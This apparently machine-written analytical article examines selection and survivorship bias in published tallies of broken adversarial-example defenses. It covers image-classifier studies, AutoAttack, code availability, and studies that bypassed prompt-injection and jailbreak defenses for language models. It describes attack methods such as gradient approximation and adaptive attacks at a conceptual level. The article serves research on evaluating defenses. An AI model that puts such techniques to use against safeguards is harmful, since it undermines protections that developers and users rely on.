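# Selection bias and survivorship in samples of broken adversarial defenses

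## How a published defense comes to be counted as broken

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual case is a photograph whose pixels have been changed too little for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier (a model that assigns pictures to categories) puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have studied such inputs closely since 2013, and much of their work is on defenses, which are published methods claimed to make a model resist a stated class of attacks. Other researchers attack the defenses. A few studies have each attacked a whole batch of defenses and counted how many failed, and those counts have become the standard evidence on how well defenses work in general. The batches were not drawn at random, so whether the counts overstate or understate the share of defenses that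 fail depends on how a defense gets from publication into a count.

### The tallies as researchers quote them

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images so that commercial chatbots misread them. An appendix describes a "persistent cycle" of new defenses and adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed against a particular defense with knowledge of how it works. Three earlier studies illustrate this cycle. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defenses from one conference worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues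 circumvented all thirteen defenses they tested.

Other publications also cite these three studies together. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites them in its taxonomy of attacks as evidence that researchers have defeated many proposed defenses. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a July paper on language models that look things up in a document store, lists them in order and calls failure under adaptive attack "the dominant historical finding" of the field. Similar tallies now exist for language-model defenses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read), cites two, in which eight of eight and twelve of twelve defenses were broken. It concludes that an attacker with enough access can evade any defense that relies on a single mechanism.

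Later papers tend to lose details when they cite these results. Zhang and colleagues write that the 2018 attacks circumvented all seven defenses, but the original claim was six completely and one partially. *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives attack success rates above 90% against the twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which had reported such rates "for most" of them. These errors matter less than the tendency to leave out which kinds of defenses were studied. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues examined only defenses that came without a mathematical proof and whose authors claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Some papers do keep to this narrower scope. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026) credits the 2018 study with a finding about "a family of" defenses, which is about as much as the study supports.

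The view that most published defenses are broken is old, and the attackers helped to spread it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". A similar sentence in their introduction cites seventeen works in support, but it doesn't give the total number of defenses proposed, which is needed to calculate the share that were broken. That total is certainly large, since *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) puts the output at hundreds of defenses a year. The three image tallies together cover thirty-two, or about two months' output at two hundred a year.

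The attackers chose which thirty-two defenses to test, so strictly the figures describe only those defenses. If the thirty-two had been drawn at random from the literature and thirty had been broken, there would be little doubt that most defenses fail, even with so small a sample. Because they were not, using the figures to judge a defense that no outsider has attacked means generalizing to a much wider population, which requires an argument about how the thirty-two came to be in the sample.

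### What counts as a break

Every serious defense comes with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may do. For images, it usually limits the distance between the original and the altered image. Athalye and colleagues call x′ an adversarial example of an image x if D(x, x′) is small, for some distance measure D, and the classifier's answer for x′ differs from the true label. A common limit is a change of at most 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Most of the defenses in the tallies are claimed to be robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the model and the defense in full, except for any random numbers the defense draws as it runs.

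Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, it would account for every permitted alteration of every input. Nobody can compute that for most networks, so researchers run the attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Researchers who test their own defense with weak attacks will therefore overstate its robustness, even if they are honest.

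An undefended classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but none after a standard attack has altered them. One team runs the same attack on a model with a new defense, finds that it still labels 600 images correctly, and publishes a paper claiming a robust accuracy of 60%. A second team reads the paper, works out why the standard attack did badly, and writes an adaptive attack that stays within the same pixel limit. Under this attack, the defended model labels only 50 images correctly, a robust accuracy of 5%.

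One attack can do much better than another under identical rules if the defense disrupts the gradient that the weaker attack relies on. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the model's error. A standard attack steps in that direction, pulls the image back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If the defense first cleans up each image with an operation that has no usable gradient, the attack stalls and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues noticed that a cleaned image closely resembles the original, so they ran each image forward through the whole defense but calculated the gradient as though the cleaning step did nothing. This gradient is only approximate, but over many steps it is good enough to find harmful changes within the limit that the standard attack missed.

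A defense is broken when someone shows, within the defense's own threat model, that it is much weaker than its authors claimed. Carlini and colleagues are strict about the threat model. If the authors claim robustness to changes of up to 1.5 under one measure of distance, the field may learn something from an attack that limits its changes under a different measure, but that attack "is not a break".

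The second condition judges a break against the defense's own claim, so a defense can be counted as partly broken even if it keeps more accuracy than one whose claim stands. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues counted a defense for handwritten digits as partly circumvented although it kept 55% accuracy. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples, kept 47% on a harder set of pictures, but Athalye and colleagues let its claim stand because their attacks had not contradicted it. Each study also sets its own threshold for "much weaker". Tramèr and colleagues aimed to bring accuracy at least partly down from the published figure, rather than to 0%, and they add that some of the techniques they attacked may still have merit.

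One working attack is enough for a defense to count as broken, but no number of failed attacks shows that it is sound. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes a defensive claim as implicitly universal and an attack claim as only existential. Certified defenses are the exception because they come with a mathematical proof of robustness within a stated limit.

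### From publication to tally

To be counted as broken, a defense must be published, obtainable, chosen, attacked, broken and reported. AI-Guardian, the defense named in the 2023 paper's title, met all six conditions. Its authors published it at a leading conference and released their models. The attacker chose it, tested an attack on 100 specially trained models, then attacked the official ones, cut their accuracy to 0% and reported the result.

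Most defenses drop out somewhere along this path. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which collects defenses to test whether language models can break them unaided, reports that the code often could not be made to run. Tramèr and colleagues write that they "cannot hope to evaluate all defenses" of recent years, and where two rested on the same idea they took one. Even a successful attack may not count, and *AutoAdvExBench* warns that success against its versions is not a definitive break of the originals, because it may have simplified a defense or set it up poorly. An attacker who fails may also move on to another target without telling anyone. Tramèr and colleagues say that they reported on every defense they initially selected, which rules out such omissions only for their thirteen.

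A defense is flawed if its robustness claim is false and sound if the claim is true. The break rate is the share of examined defenses that a study reports as broken. The failure rate is the share of all defenses in a stated population that are flawed, whether or not anyone has shown it. If flawed and sound defenses were equally likely to be included in the study, the break rate would be a fair estimate of the failure rate, apart from sampling error when the sample is small. Selection bias arises when they are not equally likely to be included. An attacker who skims fifty papers and picks the ones with an obvious mistake in the evaluation will get a larger share of flawed defenses than the population contains, while one who picks the most admired work may well get a smaller share.

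Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which the outcome determines which cases are observed. It can bias estimates of how often defenses fail in either direction. When attackers don't report failed attempts, sound defenses are left out of the count and failure looks more common than it is. A reader who assumes that every defense without a published break has withstood attack makes the opposite mistake, since many of them may never have been seriously attacked.

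### The selection ratio

Let F be the failure rate in the population, p the probability that a flawed defense is examined and reported, and q the same probability for a sound defense. The net effect can be expressed as the selection ratio, p/q, which is how many times more likely a flawed defense is than a sound one to be counted. We assume for now that attackers break every flawed defense they examine, although real attackers miss some. A sound defense never breaks, because its claim is true.

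Out of N published defenses, a tally will then contain on average N × F × p broken ones and N × (1 − F) × q unbroken ones. Divide the first quantity by the second and N cancels, which leaves, with B for the break rate,

B / (1 − B) = (p / q) × F / (1 − F)

A share divided by its complement is what gamblers call the odds, so that 60% corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In words:

**odds(break rate) = selection ratio × odds(failure rate)**

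In a hypothetical case, 60 of 100 published defenses are flawed and 40 are sound. Attackers examine half of the flawed ones and a quarter of the sound ones, and report everything they find.

| | Published | Examined | Reported broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Sound | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 |

The attackers report 30 of 40 defenses broken, a break rate of 75%, when the true failure rate is 60%. The formula gives the same result. The selection ratio is 0.50/0.25 = 2 and the true odds of failure are 1.5, so the odds in the sample are 2 × 1.5 = 3, which corresponds to 75%. Every attack was valid and every report was honest, so the extra 15 percentage points come entirely from which defenses the attackers examined.

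If attackers instead examine a quarter of the flawed defenses and half of the sound ones, they report 15 of 35 broken, about 43%. The selection ratio is now one half, and the reported share is well below the true share of flawed defenses in the literature.

Because N cancels, the size of the literature does not by itself distort the estimated failure rate. Attackers could examine one defense in a hundred and still get the rate about right, provided they examined enough defenses in total and were as likely to pick a sound one as a flawed one. But the formula describes averages. In a batch as small as thirteen, chance alone can leave out every sound defense, which makes the denominator of the odds zero.

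The overall ratio is the product of the ratios for each step, which compare how likely flawed and sound defenses are to pass that step once they reach it. Suppose flawed defenses are half as likely as sound ones to come with working code, but four times as likely to attract an attacker when they do. If the remaining steps treat both kinds alike, the overall ratio is 0.5 × 4 = 2. A bias at one step can therefore hide or cancel a bias at another, so each step needs to be examined separately. Failure looks more common than it is when the overall ratio is above one, and rarer when it is below one.

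## How the main samples were drawn

A break rate means little unless we know which defenses the attackers could have chosen. A study's sampling frame is the list of defenses its authors could select, and its inclusion rule determines which of those they test. The break rate also depends on how far a defense must fall short of its claim to count as broken, and on how much work goes into each attack. The best-known studies differ in all four respects. In one of them, the break rate can be 98%, 27% or 16%, depending only on how large a shortfall counts.

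### Taking every defense on a list

The oldest sample consists of detectors, which try to recognize adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took "the first seven papers released" on such methods, which together proposed ten detectors. They meant the list to be complete, since they claim to have broken "all existing detection methods". *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which proposes another detector, describes the ten as the recent methods they could find and adds that Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven that had come without code. Selecting by release date gives attackers little freedom to choose weak targets over strong ones.

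Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against the same three attackers. One doesn't know the detector exists, one knows it in full, and one knows its training method but can't inspect the trained copy. Results against the first two can differ greatly. One detector is an extra class in a handwritten-digit classifier, which learns to put adversarial examples there. It caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's adversarial examples. The fully informed attacker succeeded on every image, and had to alter the images only 10% more on average than with no detector (a distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05).

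All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker, but to different degrees. Five made the model no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. The number of broken detectors is therefore ten if a break means that an informed attacker gets through, but five if it means that the detector adds no protection. Against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their authors had believed.

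Using the same tests on all ten detectors makes the results comparable, but some tests went beyond what the developers had claimed. Carlini and Wagner ran two of the detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, although neither detector's developers had made claims about that dataset. A failure there isn't strictly a break, because it contradicts no claim. Both detectors also failed on handwritten digits, so excluding the CIFAR-10 results doesn't change the number of broken detectors.

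Researchers kept proposing detectors after 2017, and some used the study as a benchmark. *Adaptive Noise Reduction* follows the study's procedure and reports that its detector outperforms earlier ones against an unaware attacker, the easiest of the three attacker types to stop. Feature squeezing, another detection method, was not among the ten in the study. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, Sharma and Chen broke it in 2018 with a stronger attack.

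For the second sample, Athalye and colleagues used the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They identified twelve relevant papers and kept nine, leaving out two whose defenses came with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers who can't see inside the model. One of the nine describes a way to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images, but its authors told Athalye's team that they had not intended it as a defense.

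The attackers count six defenses as completely circumvented. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them, to 5% for the method that was not intended as a defense, and to 9% for another. A seventh kept 55% accuracy and counts as partly circumvented. The claims for adversarial training and a variant called cascade adversarial training stood. For the variant, the claimed accuracy was 16% and the attackers measured 15%, which they did not treat as a refutation.

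The break rate is therefore 78% if the partial case counts as a break and 67% if it does not. Excluding the method that was not intended as a defense lowers these rates to 75% and 63%.

Even a "complete" circumvention can leave some accuracy. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, fell to 0% accuracy when used alone. Combined with adversarial training, it was originally claimed to reach 80%, but it kept 30% under the new attack. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 30%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker.

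Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost none of the defenses in the 2017 sample, and about a third of those in the 2018 sample, had been tested with adaptive attacks by their own authors. They estimate that by 2020 nearly all new defenses had been. Break rates from 2017 and 2018 therefore mostly describe defenses whose authors had not tested them this way.

### Choosing for variety

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the improved testing had made the defenses robust. They considered only defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and that clearly illustrated some concept. They chose only one defense per idea, and only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same situations. Another team could apply the same criteria to the same conferences and choose a different thirteen defenses, which is hardly possible with a rule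 like "every uncertified white-box defense at ICLR 2018".

They explain each choice, and their reasons vary widely. They chose k-Winners-Take-All because its authors had deliberately made the gradient useless, and a successful defense of that kind would have contradicted earlier work. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, resembled defenses that others had already broken, but its authors had tested it thoroughly and concluded that it was sound. They included a defense for speech recognition because it was the only one they had seen at these conferences that didn't deal with images.

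At least one choice depended on an earlier result. After a defense that combines several models failed, the researchers picked another of the same type to see whether it would do better. The sample has three such defenses, despite the preference for one per idea.

The attackers needed only a partial drop in accuracy, but most of the drops were large. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the thirteen defenses.

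| Defense | Before the new attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |

The figures for EMPIR understate the difference, because its original evaluation allowed changes about three times as large as those the attackers used. Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, kept much more accuracy than the rest. It still counts as broken because the blending added almost nothing to the 42.5% that the underlying model scores without it.

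Some of the other results are not accuracies. The Odds are Odd, a detector, had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, which fell to 0%. Breaking a defense against attacks that change only a few pixels took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model. The speech defense raised the distortion an attacker needs from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the researchers behind every defense before submitting the paper. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply. So there is little dispute that all thirteen defenses were broken, whatever that implies about other defenses.

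Later studies also chose their samples for variety. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) selected nine defenses to represent recent work on adjusting the input or the model each time the model classifies something. They tested whether each defense made the underlying model more robust. None did so to a significant degree, and some made it weaker. This criterion differs from whether a defense falls short of its published claim, although a defense that adds no robustness will usually fail on both.

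Similar samples for language models appeared in 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses for models that use outside tools and documents, and bypassed all of them with success rates above 50%. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses, again chosen for variety, against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse), and bypassed all twelve. These studies report how often attacks succeed rather than how much accuracy is lost, so their thresholds don't convert directly into those of the image studies.

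### Running the same attacks on every available model

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave up tailored attacks to cover more defenses. They collected recent defenses from the main machine learning and computer vision conferences and tested those for which they could obtain or retrain a model. This excluded several defenses whose authors had not supplied one. The resulting sample had 58 models from 35 sources. Nearly all the sources are conference papers, but two are rejected ICLR submissions and one is a software library. All 35 count as papers below.

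They ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, with the same settings throughout. Two of the four follow the gradient, as the standard attack does, but adjust the step size automatically, because a badly chosen step size can make an attack fail on a model that isn't robust. Both start with large steps, halve the step when progress slows, and restart from the best altered image found so far.

The two gradient attacks differ in the quantity that they try to increase. One uses cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this simply by multiplying all of the model's scores by a large number, which leaves every classification unchanged. Croce and Hein therefore designed an alternative, the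 difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each class):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, max z_i is the highest score among the other classes, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. DLR is negative while the model is right and becomes positive when another class scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change DLR, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. AutoAttack uses a version of DLR that steers the image toward each of nine wrong classes in turn.

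The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Combining different attacks makes a large difference on some models. The cross-entropy attack left one version of Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy at 89.5% accuracy, while the DLR attack brought it to 0%. On k-Winners-Take-All, the attack that looks for the smallest change had no success, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

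Of the 58 models, 49 are deterministic, so they always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts. Whether the other 48 count as broken depends on the size of the drop, so the table below gives counts for four thresholds. Because some papers supplied several models, the table also counts papers, treating a paper as over a threshold if any of its models is.

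| Drop below the published accuracy | Models, of 49 | Papers, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 48 (98%) | 31 (97%) |
| More than 5 points | 21 (43%) | 17 (53%) |
| More than 10 points | 13 (27%) | 10 (31%) |
| More than 30 points | 8 (16%) | 7 (22%) |

Counting by paper raises the rate at the three higher thresholds, because many of the papers with several models included some that held up fairly well. The rule for combining a paper's models can also change the count. If every model from a paper has to lose more than 30 points, the number of papers falls from seven to five, or 16% of papers. At the 10-point threshold, the number is ten under either rule.

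The other three papers propose randomized defenses, which can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. All nine of their models scored below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. With these papers included, the counts are 12 of 35 (34%) at the 10-point threshold and 8 of 35 (23%) at the 30-point threshold. The figures for one of the three papers are less exact because Croce and Hein had to estimate its published accuracies from graphs.

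The 98% figure is a poor measure of how many defenses are broken. Of the 48 models that scored lower, 27 lost five points or less, and the smallest loss was 0.09 points. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, so a very small difference could come from the choice of images rather than a stronger attack. A two-point loss also has little bearing on whether a defense works, although it may change its ranking.

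A threshold of 30 points has the opposite fault. One defense fell from a published accuracy of 15.5% to 0.26%. It lost nearly all of its accuracy but could never have lost 30 points. A threshold of half the published accuracy also yields eight models, but it adds this defense and removes one that fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. Two sensible definitions of a break can therefore give the same rate from different sets of broken defenses.

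Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, because it needs no adjustment. When Croce and his coauthors studied test-time defenses two years later, they went back to fitting attacks to each defense.

### The samples side by side

| Study | Sampling frame | Inclusion rule | Counted as broken if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Papers that propose detectors | First seven released | An informed attacker can evade it | 10 of 10 |
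| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Defense papers accepted at ICLR 2018 | White-box claim, no proof | An attack contradicts its claim | 7 of 9, one of them partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Recent papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Illustrates a distinct idea | An attack clearly lowers the published result | 13 of 13 |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | Recent defenses, mostly from leading conferences | Working model available | No single threshold | 13 of 49 models down by more than 10 points |
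| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | Recent test-time defenses | Represents the type | It adds no significant robustness | 9 of 9 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Prompt-injection defenses for language-model agents | Variety | Attacks succeed more than half the time | 8 of 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection | Variety | Attacks bypass it, mostly with over 90% success | 12 of 12 |

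Some defenses are in more than one sample, so adding up the last column counts them twice. Four of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defenses are also among Croce and Hein's 35 papers: k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net, Ensemble Diversity and Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy. Madry and colleagues' 2018 version of adversarial training is in both the 2018 sample and Croce and Hein's. The first four samples in the table therefore have 67 entries but only 62 different defenses, if each of Croce and Hein's papers counts as one.

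Adversarial training also shows the problem with combining results that use different thresholds. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for it and accepted its robustness claim. Croce and Hein measured 44%, three points below the published figure, so it is one of their 48 models that scored lower than reported. Combining the 2018 count with the 98% figure would count the same defense once as unbroken and once as broken.

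Removing the duplicates hardly changes the combined rate. With Croce and Hein's papers judged at 10 points, the four samples contain 42 breaks in 67 entries (63%), or 38 in 62 (61%) without the duplicates. But the combined rate averages over different definitions of a break and depends heavily on how many defenses each team chose to test. The samples also share attackers, since Carlini is an author of four of the seven studies. For these reasons, the studies are not separate measurements of one underlying rate.

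### Why one sample gives 27% and another 100%

Tramèr et al. and Croce and Hein both published in 2020 and drew largely on the same conferences. They used different thresholds, attacks and lists of defenses, so their results of 13 of 13 and 13 of 49 don't necessarily contradict each other.

The choice of threshold can create or remove almost the whole gap. With a 10-point threshold for both samples, most of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defenses would count as broken, compared with only 27% of Croce and Hein's models. All six of the defenses in the earlier table from Tramèr and colleagues lost more than 10 points, and ME-Net lost more than 20 even under AutoAttack. The detector whose detection rate fell from 71.4% to 0% would also count under any reasonable equivalent threshold. If any drop in accuracy counts, Croce and Hein's rate rises to 98%, about the same as Tramèr and colleagues',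 but that comparison is less informative because it treats a loss of a tenth of a point like a loss of 50 points.

A threshold of 30 points would affect both samples. Mixup Inference lost about 13 points and would no longer count, and neither would EMPIR if judged by its published figure of 13.5%. Whether Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy would count depends on whose figures are used. Tramèr and colleagues give it an accuracy of 24% before their attack, so it could not lose 30 points, while Croce and Hein list a version that lost all of its published 31.4%.

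The break rate also depends on how much work goes into the attacks. If Croce and Hein had used only their improved cross-entropy attack, 6 of the 49 models (12%) would have lost more than 10 points. With all four attacks, 13 (27%) did. The models and the threshold were the same, so the stronger attacks account for the whole increase.

Attacks tailored to each defense might expose more weakness than AutoAttack did. The defenses that appear in both samples allow a rough check, although the two teams did not always test the same version or allow the same amount of change to the input. AutoAttack cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from a published 52.4% to 18.5%. Accuracy fell to 8% when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for longer on 500 images. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense cut accuracy to 0.16% on a different network. A tailored attack could add little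 against Ensemble Diversity, because AutoAttack had already cut the accuracy of its two versions to 1% and 0%.

All four of the shared defenses lost more than 10 points under AutoAttack. For these four, tailoring the attack changed how much accuracy was left but not whether the defense would count as broken at that threshold. In one case, AutoAttack's fixed suite did better than earlier specialists, lowering the accuracy of adversarial training to three points below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018.

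This check is seriously limited because it covers only defenses that tailored attacks are known to break. The gap depends on how such attacks would affect the 23 papers, out of 35, that lost less than 10 points under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein did not design attacks for these defenses individually, so some may be much weaker than they look. Their 27% is therefore best read as a minimum for the models they tested.

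The remaining difference comes from which defenses the two teams tested. Croce and Hein report that the most robust models in their sample use variations on adversarial training. Those models typically lost only a few points, because their developers had built on a method that works and had overstated its effect only slightly. The two claims that held up in the 2018 sample were also for adversarial training and a close relative. A sampling frame with many refinements of this method will have a lower break rate than one of separate new ideas, even if the attackers are equally skilled and use the same threshold.

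The overlap gives some idea of how strong this effect is. Of Croce and Hein's 35 papers, 12 lost more than 10 points, and those 12 include all four that Tramèr and colleagues also chose. Four papers picked at random from the 35 would all be among the 12 about 1% of the time (495 of 52,360 possible combinations). Four is a small number, and the comparison was made after the results were known. Still, it suggests that a defense in the thirteen was more likely to be badly overstated than a typical one whose model Croce and Hein could obtain. Attackers would produce that pattern by looking for weak targets, or by looking for new ideas if those fail more often than refinements of adversarial training.

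## Code and working models as a condition of attack

Croce and Hein's survey leaves out several defenses because neither models nor code were supplied for them. Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all thirteen of their defenses. The 2017 study of detectors is an exception because Carlini and Wagner reimplemented seven of the ten. Most of the break rates therefore describe defenses with working code. They are a poor guide to the rest if defenses without code are flawed at a different rate.

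### What an attacker needs to run

To follow the gradient, an attacker needs the network's weights (the numbers set by training, often millions of them) and every operation the defense performs before and after the network. Papers describe the operations but don't contain the weights. If the researchers released code without a trained model, the attacker has to train one, which can take days and won't produce exactly the same network. If they released nothing, the attacker has to write the whole defense from its description. Attacks that don't use gradients need less information, but they still need a working copy to test altered images on.

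Attackers also seem to learn more from code than from papers. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found that giving a language model a defense's paper as well as its code did not improve its attacks and sometimes made them worse. They attributed this to the models getting stuck on the code before the description could help. Tramèr and colleagues had already argued that human attackers also get more from a defense's code than from an imperfect description of it.

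Many papers describe their systems incompletely. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. All the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers) were given in 312 papers, some in 165, and none in 267. Anyone rebuilding a system from one of those 267 papers has to guess its hyperparameters.

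A wrong guess in rebuilding a defense can distort the result in either direction. If the copy lacks a step or uses a poor setting, the attack may succeed even if it would fail against the original. A bug that disrupts the gradient can make the attack fail even when the original is easy to break. Attackers can guard against both errors by first checking that the copy matches the published accuracy on ordinary images and under the paper's own attack, but the match is rarely exact.

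Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 60%, and a rebuilt copy of its model scores 56% under the same attack. If a new attack cuts the copy's accuracy to 5%, the four-point mismatch hardly matters. If it cuts the accuracy only to 52%, the loss is no bigger than the mismatch, and nobody can be sure that the original is weaker than claimed. A rebuilt copy is therefore good enough to reveal a collapse but not a modest overstatement, and most of the overstatements in Croce and Hein's survey were modest.

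### How many defenses come with working code

*AutoAdvExBench* aimed to assemble the largest collection of working defenses yet studied in one paper. It records how many papers were left at each stage of its search, which covered almost everything uploaded to arXiv over ten years.

| Stage | Papers left | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 | |
| On adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 | 1.6% |
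| Might propose a defense | 1,652 | about 16% |
| Certainly a defense, with code, and unlike the others | 211 | 13% |
| Code could be run | 46 | 22% |

The first two cuts were automatic. A simple statistical classifier picked out papers on the subject, and the language model GPT-4o then picked out those that might propose a defense. The developers accepted a fairly high number of false positives to avoid losing real defenses. Nobody knows how many of the 1,652 papers actually propose a defense.

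The cut from 1,652 papers to 211 removed papers that didn't propose a defense, papers with no link to code, and defenses that closely resembled another one on the list. Adversarial training alone has dozens of variants, and an attack on one would very likely work on the others. Because the cut combined all three criteria, the 13% of papers that remained is not the share of defense papers that release code.

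The drop from 1,652 papers to 211 is consistent with very different rates of code release. If half of the papers propose defenses and 40% of those link to code, 330 remain, and removing 119 near-duplicates leaves 211. If 80% propose defenses and only 20% of those link to code, 264 remain, and removing 53 near-duplicates also leaves 211.

For the last cut, the developers tried to run the code and gave up on most projects after a few hours of work, usually because software libraries were outdated or instructions for installing the code or training the model were missing. They stress that they are not calling these papers wrong. The count of 46 is slightly too high because the March 2025 version lists two papers twice.

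Direct measurements of code release come from security research more broadly. After the 2023 study, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) went through every paper from four applied conferences for *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*. In both studies, the researchers looked for code, tried to run it, and compared the output with the published results.

| | Machine-learning papers at top security conferences, 2013–2022 | All papers at four applied security conferences, 2013–2023 |
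|---|---|---|
| Papers | 744 | 2,009 |
| With code or similar material | 298 (40%) | 579 (29%) |
| Share of that material that ran | 44% | 35% |
| Share of all papers with reproducible results | 8% | 3.9% |

Both studies cover more than defenses. The first includes any system that uses machine learning, such as a malware detector, and the second ranges from cryptography to hardware. Both teams also stopped after an hour of debugging, while a determined attacker would keep going. But both studies, like the benchmark's search, found that most released code does not run for an outsider. Trained models are rarer still. In the 2023 study, 17% of the code releases included one, or about 7% of all the papers.

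Code can also become unavailable after publication. In the 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the most recent four years. For one project, the email address for requesting access no longer existed. Attackers who start soon after publication can therefore test some defenses whose code is gone by the time others try.

Some conferences now have committees that check whether the code for accepted papers works. The 2023 study found no statistically significant rise in code release after the first of the leading conferences introduced such a committee in 2020. The 2025 study found that code was more likely to run if a committee at one of the applied conferences had checked it. If such checks spread to the conferences that publish most defenses, later samples of broken defenses could depend less on which defenses have working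 code.

### Whether missing code hides sound defenses or flawed ones

Careful researchers may be more likely both to release their code and to propose defenses that work. Researchers who doubt their defense may hold the code back. In either case, attackers would have code for a smaller share of flawed defenses than of sound ones. The selection ratio for this step would then be below one, and the tallies would understate how often defenses fail.

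Croce and Hein's survey shows how much this could matter, because it included only defenses with a working model. Of its 49 deterministic models, 13 (27%) lost more than 10 points and 36 did not. If flawed defenses were half as likely as sound ones to come with a working model, the odds of failure among all defenses would be twice as high, and the share losing more than 10 points would be 42%. If flawed defenses were twice as likely to come with one, the share would be 15%.

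Code may also make flaws easier to find. Suppose attackers examine 100 defenses with public code and 100 without, and 60 in each group are flawed. If they break 90% of the flawed defenses with code and 40% of those without, they report 54 breaks in the first group and 24 in the second. The defenses with code then look more than twice as bad, even though equally many are flawed in both groups. The groups differ only in attack power, the probability that an examination breaks a flawed defense.

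Greater attack power brings the break rate closer to the failure rate but does not push it above, because the extra breaks are genuine. The break rate would be too high if attackers first read the code of many defenses and then pursued only those in which they had spotted a mistake.

There is little evidence on any of this. In the 2017 sample, the detectors failed with or without released code, and because neither group had survivors, it's impossible to estimate a ratio between them. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke show that releasing code doesn't guarantee a defense is sound. It isn't a strong sign of care either, since much released code doesn't run.

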